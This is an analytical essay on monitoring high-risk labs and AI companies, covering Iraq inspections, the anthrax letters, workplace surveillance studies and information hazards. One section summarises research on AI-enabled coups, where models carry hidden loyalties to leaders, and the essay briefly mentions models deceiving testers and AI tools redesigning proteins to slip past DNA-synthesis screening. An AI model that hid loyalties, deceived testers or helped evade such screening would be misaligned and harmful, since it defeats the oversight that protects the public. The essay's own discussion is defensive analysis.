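UN inspectors faced that difficulty in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council banned the country from having chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Many Iraqi factories had legitimate uses but could also have made weapons. *Remote Monitoring of Dual-Capable Biological Facilities in Iraq*, an article by the former inspector Jonathan Tucker, reports that inspectors installed more than a hundred remote-controlled cameras at such sites. From January 1995 the cameras sent images to a monitoring centre in a former Baghdad hotel.

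The equipment at chemical and biological plants in Iraq included 30 cameras at seven sites, with sensors to detect tampering, and 23 air samplers at 15 chemical sites, according to Nextgov's *Iraq foils high-tech weapons inspections* (2000). Inspectors could notice unusual activity as it happened and quickly arrange a visit if necessary.

*Observations and Lessons Learned*, a report by the UN's later inspection body, UNMOVIC, describes mixed results from cameras in Iraq. Sunlight blinded some cameras at certain hours, and dust covered lenses. Power cuts left rooms dark at night, and heat stopped some sites from relaying their signals. When a camera pointed at a particular machine, Iraq often avoided using that machine. This was partly a success because the machine wasn't being used to make weapons, but inspectors learned nothing about work elsewhere. Views of vehicles entering and leaving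 were more informative. The cameras also helped inspectors see whether Iraqis were preparing for an inspection or moving equipment because they expected an air strike.

UNMOVIC found the cameras more useful at missile sites than at biological ones, and complained that reviewing the footage took considerable time and manpower. It also thought the cameras probably deterred illicit work.

Microbes differ from missiles because, as Tucker told RFE/RL, the equipment in a vaccine plant could also make anthrax. *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (Tucker, 1996) recounts a warning from Rolf Ekeus, who led the inspections, that a chemical plant might make weapons for a month or two and then return to permitted work, and that biology posed the same problem. A viewer in Baghdad would have seen tanks, pipes and technicians whether the plant was making weapons or doing permitted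 work.

Equipment and import records exposed the weapons programme at Al Hakam, a plant in the desert outside Baghdad. Iraq said the plant made animal feed and pesticide, but inspectors found equipment that didn't suit those products and traced imports of growth media, the nutrients used to culture bacteria. Iraq had imported 42 tonnes before 1991, of which inspectors could find only 22, according to The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*. Iraqi officials claimed hospitals had used the rest. Tucker put hospital demand at less than 200 kilograms a year, so the missing 20 tonnes would have lasted at least a century. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that Al Hakam had produced biological weapons.

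Cameras could hardly have caught this production, since inspectors installed them years afterwards. Even visitors who walked around the plant misread it. Many inspectors assumed that nobody would make such agents without equipment to protect the workers, but Iraq had accepted the risk. People watching on a screen would have been at least as likely to make this mistake.

Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, who managed the biological monitoring in Iraq, considered unannounced visits by knowledgeable inspectors the most powerful tool. She also noted that nobody has found evidence of prohibited biological work there during the monitored years, 1995 to 1998. That result cannot be attributed to the cameras alone, because the system also included inventories, import records and resident inspectors. *Lessons from UNSCOM and IAEA regarding remote monitoring and air sampling* (1996), from Sandia National Laboratories,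 also concluded that cameras could not replace trained people on site.

### When the cameras go dark

The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, and Iraq dismantled the video system. In August 2000 the CIA told Congress that Iraq's weapons programmes were difficult to assess without access on the ground and that the country might have up to 6,000 hidden chemical weapons. UNMOVIC later found that Iraq had pursued forbidden missile work between 1999 and 2002. But after the 2003 invasion, searchers found no revived chemical or biological weapons programme. The loss of monitoring had hidden one real violation and made other suspected violations harder to disprove.

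Iran cut off IAEA monitoring in stages. From February 2021 it let cameras run at its nuclear sites but withheld the footage, promising to hand it over if governments restored the 2015 nuclear deal. In June 2022 it had cameras removed, and it later agreed to reinstall some, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Affirms Reinstalling Surveillance Cameras in Iran*. After Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the agency lost access altogether. Inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites by November, but the IAEA (2025) said that restoring full inspections would require more cooperation.

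The IAEA could not carry out safeguards in North Korea between the end of 2002 and July 2007, and has carried out none since April 2009, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024). Outsiders now rely on satellite images, airborne particles and earthquake sensors. An article hosted by Georgia Tech calls this a loss of "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken chain of checks that shows where material has been. A replacement camera cannot show what happened during the gap.

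National regulators have more power over a lab than the IAEA has over a country. They could require a lab to stop risky work whenever the feed fails and not resume until an inspector has checked the stocks. The CDC ordered a much broader stop at Texas A&M in 2007. Without such a rule, a lab could avoid observation by disconnecting a cable and claiming that the network had failed.

### Who watches 400,000 hours

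If a lab had 200 staff who each worked 2,000 hours a year, and cameras recorded all of their work, the lab would have 400,000 hours of footage a year. Watching it all at normal speed would take 200 full-time reviewers, one for each worker.

Software could pick out suspicious moments. This example assumes one false alarm per 100 hours of footage, one real incident in the year, and a 90 per cent chance that the software spots it. Reviewers would get about 4,000 alarms a year, or 16 per working day, and at most one would be real. At five minutes each, checking them all would take 333 hours, or about two months for one person.

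A second program could then examine each alarm. If it dismissed 95 per cent of the false alarms and kept 90 per cent of the real ones, 200 false alarms would remain. Reviewers could check those in about 17 hours, but the chance of the real incident reaching them would fall to 81 per cent.

| Method | Human time per year | Chance the incident reaches a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Watch everything at normal speed | 400,000 hours | 100% |
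| Watch everything at 20 times normal speed | 20,000 hours | 100% |
| Check alarms from one program | 333 hours | 90% |
| Check alarms that also pass a second program | 17 hours | 81% |

These rates are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. With one false alarm every hour instead of every 100 hours, a lab using a single program would need about 17 full-time reviewers. The software might also be worse at detecting a careful insider than an accident, because the insider would try to look normal. A reviewer who has dismissed 3,000 false alarms in a row may well also dismiss a real one.

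Live monitoring adds a staffing cost that better software doesn't remove. Keeping one guard room seat filled day and night takes 8,760 hours a year, more than four full-time jobs. Someone also has to be able to respond. BSL-4 labs have telephones with flashing lights, panic buttons and often radios, so a guard can question a worker without putting on a protective suit. If nobody can respond within minutes, a live feed offers little advantage over footage reviewed the next morning.

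Recording less is the cheapest way to reduce the load. If each of the CDC's 67 cameras filmed two one-hour procedures on 250 days a year, they would produce 33,500 hours of footage. At three minutes per procedure, supervisors could check every procedure in 1,675 hours, less than one full-time job. A large agency could afford that, but most of the working day would go unfilmed. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* lists AI tools among its priorities, and such tools may eventually make broader coverage practical.

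### Sending the feed to everyone

A lab that livestreamed to the public would have to point its cameras away from keypads, labels and written protocols, since footage can help attackers as well as watchdogs. It would also lose control over how long the footage is kept, because any viewer could save a copy.

Before its BSL-4 lab opened, Boston University let a science webcast film inside. Ronald Corley, one of the lab's leaders, said that such a tour would be impossible once the lab was working. Security staff watched the film first and had some scenes removed, according to Boston University's *Video Offers Glimpse of Biosafety Level 4 Lab*. A livestream would leave no time for this review. A one-day delay would allow it, but the lab could then remove embarrassing scenes along with dangerous ones.

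Viewers would watch for free, but they would also raise false alarms. If 50,000 people followed the feed and one in ten sent a mistaken report each year, the lab would get 5,000 false alarms a year, more than from the software in the example above. Unlike a supervisor who knows the day's experiment, a stranger may not know whether a missing step is a shortcut or an approved change. The lab could choose to investigate only when several viewers flagged the same moment, much as Bostrom suggested for his panels of citizens, but it might then miss a subtle violation that only one expert noticed.

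Public viewers have one major advantage over a lab's guards because they don't work for the lab. Guards who see the director break a rule may have to report it to the director. A public feed would make such footage harder to hide, and viewers would notice if the feed went blank. If the cameras digitally signed their footage, viewers could check that nobody had altered it, but they still couldn't see what happened off camera.

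An independent inspector with a private feed offers much of the protection of a public feed without showing the lab to everyone. But if the inspector is dishonest or the government doesn't want to know what is happening, only the public feed still helps.

### What video cannot show

A camera can show a worker moving liquid between two tubes, but not which genes the virus in them carries or why the worker wants it. To interpret the scene, a reviewer would need the approved protocol, the freezer log, the labels and perhaps a laboratory test of the sample. Video is much better at showing whether someone entered alone at night, opened a particular freezer or skipped a visible safety step.

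Logs are more useful than cameras in an AI company, where office video shows little but typing. If an engineer secretly changed a model's training to make the model favour the company's chief executive, a log could show which account changed the training code, when the job started and which chips ran it. Logs could also cover engineers working from home and AI agents running experiments, which office cameras would miss.

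Logs also have weaknesses, since an administrator might delete entries or someone might use a colleague's account. Immediately copying each entry to a system that the company's administrators cannot alter would help protect against deletion. A camera at the door could help detect account misuse by showing whether the account's owner was in the building, much as BSL-4 labs combine film with freezer records. Cameras in a data centre could also show someone attaching a storage device to a machine or removing equipment.

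Filming engineers' screens is a poor substitute for logs, because it would capture the same information in a form that is harder to search and would expose secrets unrelated to safety. A US military design standard, *UFC 4-021-02NF*, advises against cameras where they may compromise classified material. It also warns that hackers may get into remote video systems, so a developer that installed cameras would have to keep them on a separate network from the model weights.

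## Whether being watched reduces misuse

Watching a lab could reduce misuse in four ways. People who expect to get caught may never attempt it. An observer may notice an attempt in time to stop it. A recording may identify the culprit afterwards. And rivals who can see what a lab is doing may stop assuming the worst. These effects have different requirements, so an arrangement that achieves one can easily fail to achieve the others.

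### What each effect needs

Deterrence depends on what the would-be offender believes. *Body-worn cameras to prevent workplace aggression among ticket inspectors*, the protocol for a randomised trial, describes two ways a camera might change behaviour. It signals a higher chance of getting caught, and it makes people more conscious of how they look to others. The chance of getting caught is itself the product of several smaller chances:

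chance of getting caught = chance the camera records the act × chance someone reviews the footage × chance the reviewer recognises the act × chance anyone responds

Adding cameras can do little to increase the chance of catching misuse if staff review only a small share of the footage. Suppose a hypothetical lab's cameras cover 90 per cent of the work, staff review 10 per cent of the footage, reviewers recognise misuse 50 per cent of the time, and managers act on 80 per cent of reports. The chance of getting caught is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 3.6 per cent. Covering all the work would raise it to 4 per cent, whereas reviewing all the footage would raise it to 36 per cent. Deterrence also depends on the penalty and on what the person stands to gain. A researcher with a career to lose may be deterred by a chance of getting caught that would not deter someone who expects to die or to control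 the courts afterwards.

Observers can stop misuse only if they act before it is complete. Training a large AI model takes weeks or months, so a daily check of the logs could catch an unapproved run before it finishes. Someone can pocket a vial in seconds, so a daily check would come too late to prevent the theft.

Investigators have much more time to identify a culprit after an attack, provided the lab kept a record that links the act to a person. Identifying the culprit then is too late for the first victims, but it may prevent a second attack, and it makes the threat of punishment believable.

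Reassuring a rival is different because the rival must believe that the record is genuine and that nothing important happens off camera. Without that confidence, rivals can suspect more than the facts support, as happened with Iraq after the inspectors left in 1998. But Garfinkel (2018) noted that checking an arms agreement can reveal details of weapons or a private lab's intellectual property, and a country that fears this may refuse the inspections that would calm its rivals. Even an honest record can cause alarm, since a company that learns from a public log that it is far behind may hurry.

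| Effect | What it needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | A believable chance of getting caught and a penalty that matters | The offender accepts the penalty or expects to escape it |
| Stopping an attempt | Quick review and someone able to intervene | The act is fast or looks like normal work |
| Identifying the culprit | A record that lasts and names a person | The lab deletes the record, or nobody is left to punish the offender |
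| Reassuring rivals | Proof that the record is genuine and complete | Work could be going on elsewhere |

### The anthrax letters

In an interview in *The labs where monsters live* (Baptista, Lew and colleagues, 2020), biodefence researcher Gregory Koblentz called insiders the greatest security challenge for BSL-4 labs. The best-documented case of insider misuse is the anthrax letters. In September and October 2001, someone mailed at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two US senators and several media organisations, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him.

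According to ProPublica's *New Evidence Disputes Case Against Bruce E. Ivins*, Ivins swiped a security card whenever he entered or left the sealed suite where he kept a flask of anthrax, so the institute had a precise record of his visits. The rules at the time let him work there alone. The US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) puts his evening and weekend time in the suite at 8 hours and 48 minutes from January to July 2001, or about an hour and a quarter a month. He then spent more than 11 hours there in August, 31 in September and 16 in October, but only three in December. He was alone in the suite for over two hours on each of the three nights before the first mailing period, and he went in on eight consecutive nights before the second.

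There is no sign that anyone at the institute questioned these hours at the time. FBI agents asked Ivins about them in March 2005, according to Rockwood (2011) in *The Anthrax Files*. A comparison of key-card records, staff timesheets and lab notebooks was still in progress in September 2006, according to an FBI memo in The Black Vault, an archive of released government documents.

The delay is easier to understand given that the FBI looked into more than 1,000 people. Investigators could use card records to see who had been in a room, but not to work out which room mattered. In 2007, genetic tests finally led them to conclude that the spores descended from the flask in Ivins's suite. The records then became much more useful, partly because they helped clear people. Steven Hatfill, a former Army scientist whom the FBI had pursued for years, had never had access to the suites that held the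 flask. A commercial lab in the Midwest had received spores from the same flask, and 42 people had entered the room where it kept them. None of its researchers worked there alone, and staff stayed late on only four nights, always in pairs, which helped the FBI rule out the whole lab.

Whether Ivins's hours point to guilt remains in dispute. He told investigators that he went to the suite to escape a difficult home life and a security guard who bothered him. The Justice Department accepted that checking a colleague's mice explained a short visit on five of the nights, but found nothing in his notebooks to explain the rest. *The FBI Responds To “The Anthrax Files”* (Wiser and Detzel, 2011) reported that Ivins often worked late elsewhere in the Army complex and that colleagues said he had animal experiments under way. The FBI replied that he had never before spent such long hours alone in the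 sealed suites and never did so again.

The rest of the case is largely circumstantial. ProPublica reported that the FBI never proved that Ivins made the powder, wrote the letters or drove to the mailbox in Princeton, New Jersey. A National Academy of Sciences panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from, although it supported an association with the flask. A separate panel reviewed Ivins's psychiatric records and concluded that they supported the Justice Department's case.

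### What cameras would have added

Film of the suite would have been most useful for settling this argument, because it might have shown Ivins using equipment that his recorded experiments did not require, or looking after mice. Either finding would have helped an investigation that took more than 600,000 working hours and led the government to pay Hatfill $5.8 million.

However, the footage would have had to survive until agents asked Ivins about his hours. If the institute had kept footage for three years, as American labs later had to do when footage counted as an official record, it could have deleted the September 2001 footage before then. Scientists had identified the strain as a laboratory strain by early October 2001, so the FBI could have prevented this by ordering every lab that had it to preserve its footage.

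Preventing the attack would have required someone to read the records as they came in. Ivins's August hours were already nine times his monthly average. A supervisor who received that figure on September 1 could have asked him about it more than two weeks before the first mailing. The institute already had the card reader, so a monthly list of unusual hours would have cost very little. The list might still have failed to prevent the attack, because a senior anthrax researcher could easily have given a plausible reason for extra work with anthrax. Guards or members of the public watching live video would also have had difficulty telling legitimate work from preparation for an attack.

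A rule against working alone might have done more, because a partner could have noticed an unexplained task or, if Ivins was innocent, vouched for him. LeDuc and colleagues noted that several people usually work near each other in a BSL-4 lab, so a two-person rule matters mainly during evenings, weekends and holidays, which were the hours in dispute in Ivins's case. The directors rejected the rule partly because the second person would face unnecessary danger. That is a good reason in a room with Ebola virus, but a weaker one in a lab where the staff are vaccinated against what they handle.

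Even if the suite had been watched closely, there would have been other ways to misuse anthrax. *Secret Reports* (Gordon and Engelberg, 2011) described two security reviews from 2002 which found that a worker could have walked out of the institute with a few drops of anthrax. A team from Sandia National Laboratories concluded that such a theft would be hard to detect, because the worker could grow more to replace what was missing. The Justice Department argued that the sender still needed a sophisticated lab to prepare the spores. If that is right, the sender had to spend many hours in a well-equipped place, where observation was more likely to work. But a thief who wanted only a starter culture would have been on camera for just a minute or two.

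People who disagree about Ivins's guilt agree that he should not have had the access he did. The panel that reviewed his psychiatric records said his history should have disqualified him from a security clearance. Claire Fraser-Liggett, a geneticist whose tests helped link the flask to the letters, said she would have voted to acquit him but that he should not have had access to a potential bioweapon. American labs now run personnel reliability programmes, which check staff for signs of mental or financial distress, blackmail or radicalisation. These checks are probably more useful against a lone insider than a camera in the room, though they are also more intrusive and could discourage staff from seeking treatment.

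### When the leaders are the insiders

Ivins had supervisors who could have stopped him. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers a harder case, in which the people misusing a powerful AI system run the company or government that controls it. Someone who wants to seize power has always needed soldiers, officials and technicians to help, and any of them might refuse or reveal the plan. Davidson and his co-authors argue that advanced AI could do much of these people's work, so a very small group might no longer need anyone else's consent.

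The paper describes several routes. A leader could replace human staff with AI systems that obey only the leader. A company could build hidden loyalties into models that armies and ministries then use. Or a few executives could keep exclusive access to a model that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

When a group tries to seize control of a country, observation after the fact is nearly worthless, because a group that succeeded would control the investigators. Deterrence is also weak when the plotters have so much to gain, unless they expect someone to stop them before they win. Being watched therefore does little to prevent a takeover unless people whom the leaders cannot dismiss detect the plot early.

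For example, a chief executive might tell thousands of copies of an unreleased model to look for weaknesses in military networks. A log would show the instructions, the account and the computing power used, but it would be of little use if it went only to a security chief who reported to the same executive. If an outside auditor received a copy that the company could not alter, the auditor could raise the alarm within hours. But if the government were part of the plot, the alarm would help only if it reached a wider audience. This is the best argument for giving the public at least some of the information.

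The public would not need to see every instruction. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers publish what their models can do, write rules against helping with coups, audit models for hidden loyalties, and share access to powerful capabilities with several independent groups. Publishing capabilities is especially important because people can't object to a capability they don't know about. Audits are less certain to work because a hidden loyalty might appear only in rare circumstances.

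Nobody has attempted such a coup, so these are arguments about how observation could work rather than evidence that it does. As AI systems take over a lab's work, fewer employees remain who could notice misuse and report it. Cameras and staff surveys would miss this problem, and logs would have to replace those employees as witnesses.

### Handwashing and body cameras

No AI company has livestreamed its work, so the best evidence on behaviour comes from other workplaces. The most encouraging result is from *Using high-technology to enforce low-technology safety measures* (2012), a study of hand hygiene in a 17-bed intensive care unit. Researchers pointed cameras at every sink and hand-sanitiser dispenser, and sensors in the doorways recorded people coming and going. Remote auditors checked whether staff cleaned their hands on entering or leaving a room. During the first 16 weeks staff received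 no feedback, and they cleaned their hands 6.5 per cent of the time (3,933 of 60,542). Then electronic boards in the hallways began to display the results, and supervisors received summaries by email. The rate was 81.6 per cent over the next 16 weeks and 87.9 per cent over the following 75.

The cameras were there throughout, so they alone cannot explain the increase from 6.5 to 81.6 per cent. *High tech handwashing*, in Today's Hospitalist, attributed it to healthcare workers' competitiveness and fear of public embarrassment. The unit had no comparison ward, and another change during those two years could have contributed, but the increase is too large to dismiss.

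Inspectors who visit in person see better behavior than usual. *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation* reports that hospital auditors worried that staff washed their hands more when they noticed someone watching. Earlier studies suggested that auditors should stay no more than 10 to 20 minutes to get accurate figures. If a lab is inspected twice a year, its staff will probably behave better on those two days than on others.

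*A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (2019) compared officers with and without cameras in Washington DC. Among the 2,224 officers in the trial, cameras had very small and statistically insignificant effects on the use of force, civilian complaints, other police activity and court outcomes. Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison. However, officers often attend the same incidents, so some without cameras may have behaved as if they were being filmed, which would hide part of any effect.

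*Body‐worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the wider research and found that cameras had no consistent effect on most behaviour. Cameras could reduce complaints, but it was unclear whether this was because officers behaved better or because people reported less. Results on the use of force varied enough to suggest that cameras may reduce it under some conditions.

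One such condition may be that somebody reviews the footage. *Does automated feedback impact the acceptability of AI-generated police body worn camera* describes six-month trials of software that reviews body-camera recordings, which two Arizona police departments began in 2024. The trials, with 35 officers in one and 55 in the other, are too small to reveal much about rare events such as serious uses of force, but they could show whether officers accept that kind of review.

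### The curtained factory and the Federal Reserve

Observation can also make work worse. *The Transparency Paradox* (2012) describes a study by Ethan Bernstein of Harvard Business School at a huge mobile phone factory in China, where an open floor let managers see every production line. He placed students on the lines as ordinary workers. They learned that their colleagues had found faster ways of working but hid them when a manager approached, because following the official method was easier than explaining a better one. When Bernstein put curtains around some of the lines, their output rose by 10 to 15 per cent compared with lines that stayed open.

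The workers behind the curtains could still see each other, but they were no longer judged by people who might punish harmless departures from the rules. Fear of such judgment could make AI researchers on a public feed more cautious about trying odd ideas. Privacy is harder to justify in a high-containment lab, where an unofficial shortcut might release a pathogen and managers ought to know about it. But the factory workers easily staged a performance for visitors, and lab staff might do the same on camera to hide unsafe shortcuts.

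The closest precedent for public access to expert discussion is the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Its interest-rate committee had taped its meetings for years, and most members believed that staff erased the tapes after writing the minutes. In 1993 they learned that transcripts existed, and the committee agreed to publish them after a five-year delay. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat compared the discussions before and after this change. They used software to identify the topics in each speech and compared new members with experienced ones, on the theory that newcomers had more reason to worry about their reputations.

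Newcomers prepared better once they knew the public would read their words, covering more topics when discussing the economy and using more figures. They also became more guarded, as critics of openness say people do, interrupting less during the debate on policy and staying closer to the chairman's topics. Hansen and his co-authors judged that the better preparation mattered more, because newcomers' contributions had more influence on the discussion afterwards. A live audience might have had a larger chilling effect than readers five years later.

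### Why the results differ

| Workplace | Who watched | What followed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care unit | Remote auditors | Scores on hallway boards and reports to supervisors | Hand hygiene rose from 6.5% to 81.6% |
| Washington DC police | Cameras on some officers | Footage available if someone needed it | No clear change |
| Chinese phone factory | Managers on the floor | Workers expected criticism for unofficial methods | Output rose 10 to 15% behind curtains |
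| Federal Reserve | The public, five years later | Possible damage to reputations | Better preparation, less open debate |

Monitoring could work at the hospital because staff performed a simple action thousands of times a week, an auditor could recognise it at once, and everyone soon saw the score. Police officers use force less often and in confusing situations, and reasonable people may disagree about the same footage. Most officers also had little reason to expect anyone to review footage of an ordinary shift.

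Like handwashing, routine safety steps in a biology lab, such as wearing a mask or heating a sample for ten minutes, are easy to observe, so prompt feedback would probably improve compliance with them too. An AI company could get similar results by displaying how often each team completed a required safety test before starting a training run.

Deliberate misuse differs from all of these examples. The offender tries to look normal, may need to succeed only once, and will not mind a poor score on a hallway board. The studies give some reason to expect fewer careless mistakes, but they offer hardly any evidence about theft or sabotage. A trial could not easily provide that evidence, so governments will have to decide without it. If one BSL-4 lab in a thousand suffered serious insider misuse each year, the 69 labs that Global BioLabs counted in 2023 would produce about one case every 14 or 15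 years. If cameras halved that rate, there would be about one case every 29 years.

None of the four workplaces had a live public audience either. The hospital's success came from trained auditors and colleagues, which supports using inspectors and internal scoreboards rather than livestreaming. The public may still be needed to watch leaders, whom employees cannot easily embarrass or discipline, but these studies did not test that.

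### Lost candour

Safety work depends on people reporting awkward problems early. An engineer who suspects that a new model is deceiving its testers should be able to write "I think this is dangerous" before having proof. If competitors, journalists and lawyers could read the message immediately, the engineer might phone a colleague instead, and later investigators would lack a written warning they needed. Staff in a high-containment lab might hide a torn glove if they expected thousands of strangers to see the incident report that evening.

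This is a strong objection to broadcasting meetings and private messages, but a much weaker one to recording actions. A freezer log or a list of training runs doesn't require anyone to express an opinion. Labs could make those records available quickly and either keep discussions private or release them years later, as the Federal Reserve does. A long delay would protect candour but rule out using the discussions for early detection, so detecting misuse in progress would depend on the faster records.

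Software could also limit what people see. Garfinkel compared this to a bomb-sniffing dog, which lets a police officer check a bag for explosives without looking through the owner's belongings. A program could search staff messages for signs of a planned theft and show a reviewer only the suspicious ones, which would expose far less than a public feed. But staff would still know that a program was reading their messages, and someone with an unpopular but innocent concern might not trust it to recognize the concern as innocent.

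### Work that moves out of view

People can respond to monitoring by breaking a different rule. In *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) studied an American requirement that truck drivers record their working hours with electronic devices. They reasoned that drivers who could no longer falsify their hours might commit other offences that the devices didn't record. In an earlier analysis of the requirement, they had found that drivers for small companies broke the hours rules less often. But those drivers also drove unsafely more often, apparently to make up for lost time, and accidents did not fall.

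Iraq often stopped using machines that UN cameras could see, and labs could adapt to monitoring too. If managers at a lab under pressure to finish an experiment checked only whether staff followed the filmed steps, workers might rush the unfilmed ones. An AI company that had to publish its training runs might describe a forbidden experiment as routine testing, or ask a contractor to run it.

Moving work to avoid monitoring is still difficult, but the difficulty differs greatly between the two industries. Training a frontier model takes so many chips that an inspector who accounts for them can rule out most other sites. Smaller experiments are easier to move, as is misuse of a finished model by someone who has copied its weights. A biologist needs much less, and could take a starter culture from a watched lab and continue in an ordinary one, out of view of the first lab's cameras. Displacement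 is therefore a serious weakness of any plan to prevent biological misuse by filming registered labs. For large AI training runs, it is mainly a reason to count the chips as well as read the logs.

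## How openness can spread dangerous know-how

Anyone who can watch a lab can learn from it, and a few viewers may want to copy its most dangerous work. This is the main reason biologists sometimes withhold results, and it applies more strongly to live records than to finished papers.

### When a disclosure leads to harm

A disclosure helps attackers only if it is new to them, they can use it, and it is what they were missing. Suppose a group wants to grow a dangerous bacterium and has a good textbook protocol but no live sample. A lab that posts a slightly better protocol adds almost nothing to the danger. If, however, the group has a sample and trained staff but keeps failing at one step, a single notebook entry about how another scientist got past that step could be enough for it to succeed.

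Risk assessments therefore tend to focus on what a disclosure adds. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a proposal for testing AI models, counts only the gain in an attacker's abilities beyond what other public research and tools would allow. This test is sensible for one document but works less well when fifty labs apply it separately, because each can truthfully say that its own disclosure adds little, while a patient reader can combine all fifty.

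Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" in 2011 and distinguished several types. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genome of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from learning that something is possible, even without the details. An attention hazard comes from pointing out which of many public facts are the dangerous ones. Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote in a 1999 memo that his side had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept warning how easily people could make them. Journalists found the memo on a computer in Kabul. Redaction can remove hazardous data, but readers of a paper with its methods blacked out still learn that the experiment worked.

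### What text, logs and video convey

A genetic sequence, the order of the letters in an organism's DNA or RNA, is the easiest kind of detailed knowledge to pass on because people can copy it perfectly as a computer file. Written protocols are also easy to share. Tacit knowledge is skill that people find hard to write down, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy.

| | Published text | Live research log | Video |
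|---|---|---|---|
| Idea that something is possible | Yes, in a sentence | Yes, often before publication | Rarely, without an explanation |
| Genetic sequence | Yes, exactly | Yes, if the files are public | Only if a screen is legible |
| Written protocol | Yes, though often abbreviated | Yes, with failed attempts and corrections | Partly: the order and timing of visible steps |
| Tacit skill | Poorly | Partly, through notes on what went wrong | Hand movements well, judgement poorly |

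Sceptics about biological terrorism have long argued that written information isn't enough. *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay on AI and biological risk, compares biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and failing repeatedly under supervision. *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion* cites interviews with the scientists who first built poliovirus from its published sequence. Repeating their experiment was slow and very difficult even for virologists who knew the system.

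The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, had also tried to make biological weapons and failed. According to *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, one study of the cult suggested that chemists may be able to work from documents, while biological weapons seem to require more hands-on knowledge. The sociologist Harry Collins would see a less sharp difference, since he has argued that people need tacit knowledge even to use a bread machine that comes with instructions.

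Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, accept that expert judgement takes years to acquire but argue that the simplest forms of misuse do not require it. A beginner can learn basic techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. They also point out that experts could write down some tacit knowledge but usually don't bother.

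Troubleshooting knowledge is the kind that matters most for live research logs. A scientific paper describes what worked, usually briefly. A live log would also show what failed, what the scientist suspected had gone wrong and what fixed the problem, which could help someone stuck on a dangerous experiment.

Video can teach some laboratory skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial in which beginners rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, including beginners who had access to several of the best models. The researchers suggested that demonstration may convey skills such as sterile technique better than text does. The hazard from a camera therefore depends on what it films. Close-up footage of skilled hands can teach technique, but footage of a freezer door, which could help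 catch a thief, teaches almost nothing about biology.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011, two teams independently altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu might spread among people. Ron Fouchier led the team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but very rarely spread between people. The teams submitted their papers to the journals *Science* and *Nature*.

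The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out details that would let someone repeat the work. Members thought that the harm from a pandemic could be enormous, that nobody could take the details back after publication, and that most readers did not need them. The government would find a way to give the full papers to the scientists and health officials who needed them.

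Opponents replied that people monitoring bird flu needed to know which genetic changes to look for. They said other scientists also needed the details to check the results and test vaccines. Some doubted that secrecy was still possible, because Fouchier had described his work at a conference and many people had seen the manuscripts. In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

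Experts convened by the World Health Organization in Geneva that February favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, partly because nobody had a practical system for deciding who would receive the restricted version. In late March, the American board considered revised manuscripts. Fouchier's made it clearer that ferrets infected through the air had not died, contrary to what many people had assumed. The board voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. The majority thought that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse and that their details could improve monitoring.

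Michael Osterholm, who voted against Fouchier's paper, complained that the meeting had been arranged to favour publication. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government made him obtain an export licence.

The board's members had to choose between sharing the details with everyone and sharing them with almost no one, because there was no system for giving them only to selected readers. There was still no such system when a workshop met nearly three years later, according to the National Research Council's *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015). When someone asked whether scientists should keep releasing the sequences of pandemic pathogens, Kawaoka answered that restricted information would be hard to use well until there was a mechanism for controlling access. The microbiologist David Relman wanted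 to treat sequences found in nature differently from those that scientists had deliberately made more dangerous.

Later events have not settled the dispute. There is no public evidence that anyone has misused either paper, but an attempt would probably be secret. Laboratories that track bird flu check new samples for changes that experiments have linked to spread among mammals, which is the benefit supporters promised. Concern then shifted from publication to the experiments themselves, and the US government paused some gain-of-function work on influenza and coronaviruses from 2014 to 2017 (DiEuliis and Giordano, 2022, *The Need for Modernization of Biosecurity in the Post-COVID World*).

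### Redesigned proteins and vetted readers

Companies that make DNA to order compare customers' requests with known dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) found that freely available AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that the companies' software often failed to recognise them. They published the paper openly but restricted some details to vetted readers.

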